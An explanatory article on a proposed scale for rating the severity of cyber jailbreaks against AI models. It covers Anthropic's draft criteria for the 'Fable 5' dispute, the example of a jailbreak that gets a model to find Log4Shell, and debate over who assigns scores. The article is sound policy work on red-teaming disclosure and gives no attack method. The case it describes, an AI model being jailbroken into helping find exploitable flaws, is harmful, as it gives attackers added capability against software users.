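The dispute over Fable 5 would have been easier to settle if the government and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious jailbreak. By July 3, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it, Anthropic had published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores four things:

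- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total puts the jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic's account suggests that the Amazon technique would get this score, because weaker models could match its results.

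Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it means that jailbreaks of a well-guarded model become less severe on the scale if a competitor releases a poorly guarded model with the same abilities. A government deciding whether to restrict one product may want that comparison, but one worried about the total danger from all models would need to look at the competitor too.

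A jailbreak's score may also depend on who assigns it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. Gleave has unusually good access as the leader of FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers. A published scale would at least show which score the two sides disagree about.

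The three criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's November 2026 proposal closely match the first three in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Shared criteria would help a bank compare reports from different suppliers. But if each supplier still grades jailbreaks of its own model, the bank has reason to ask for the evidence behind a low score.
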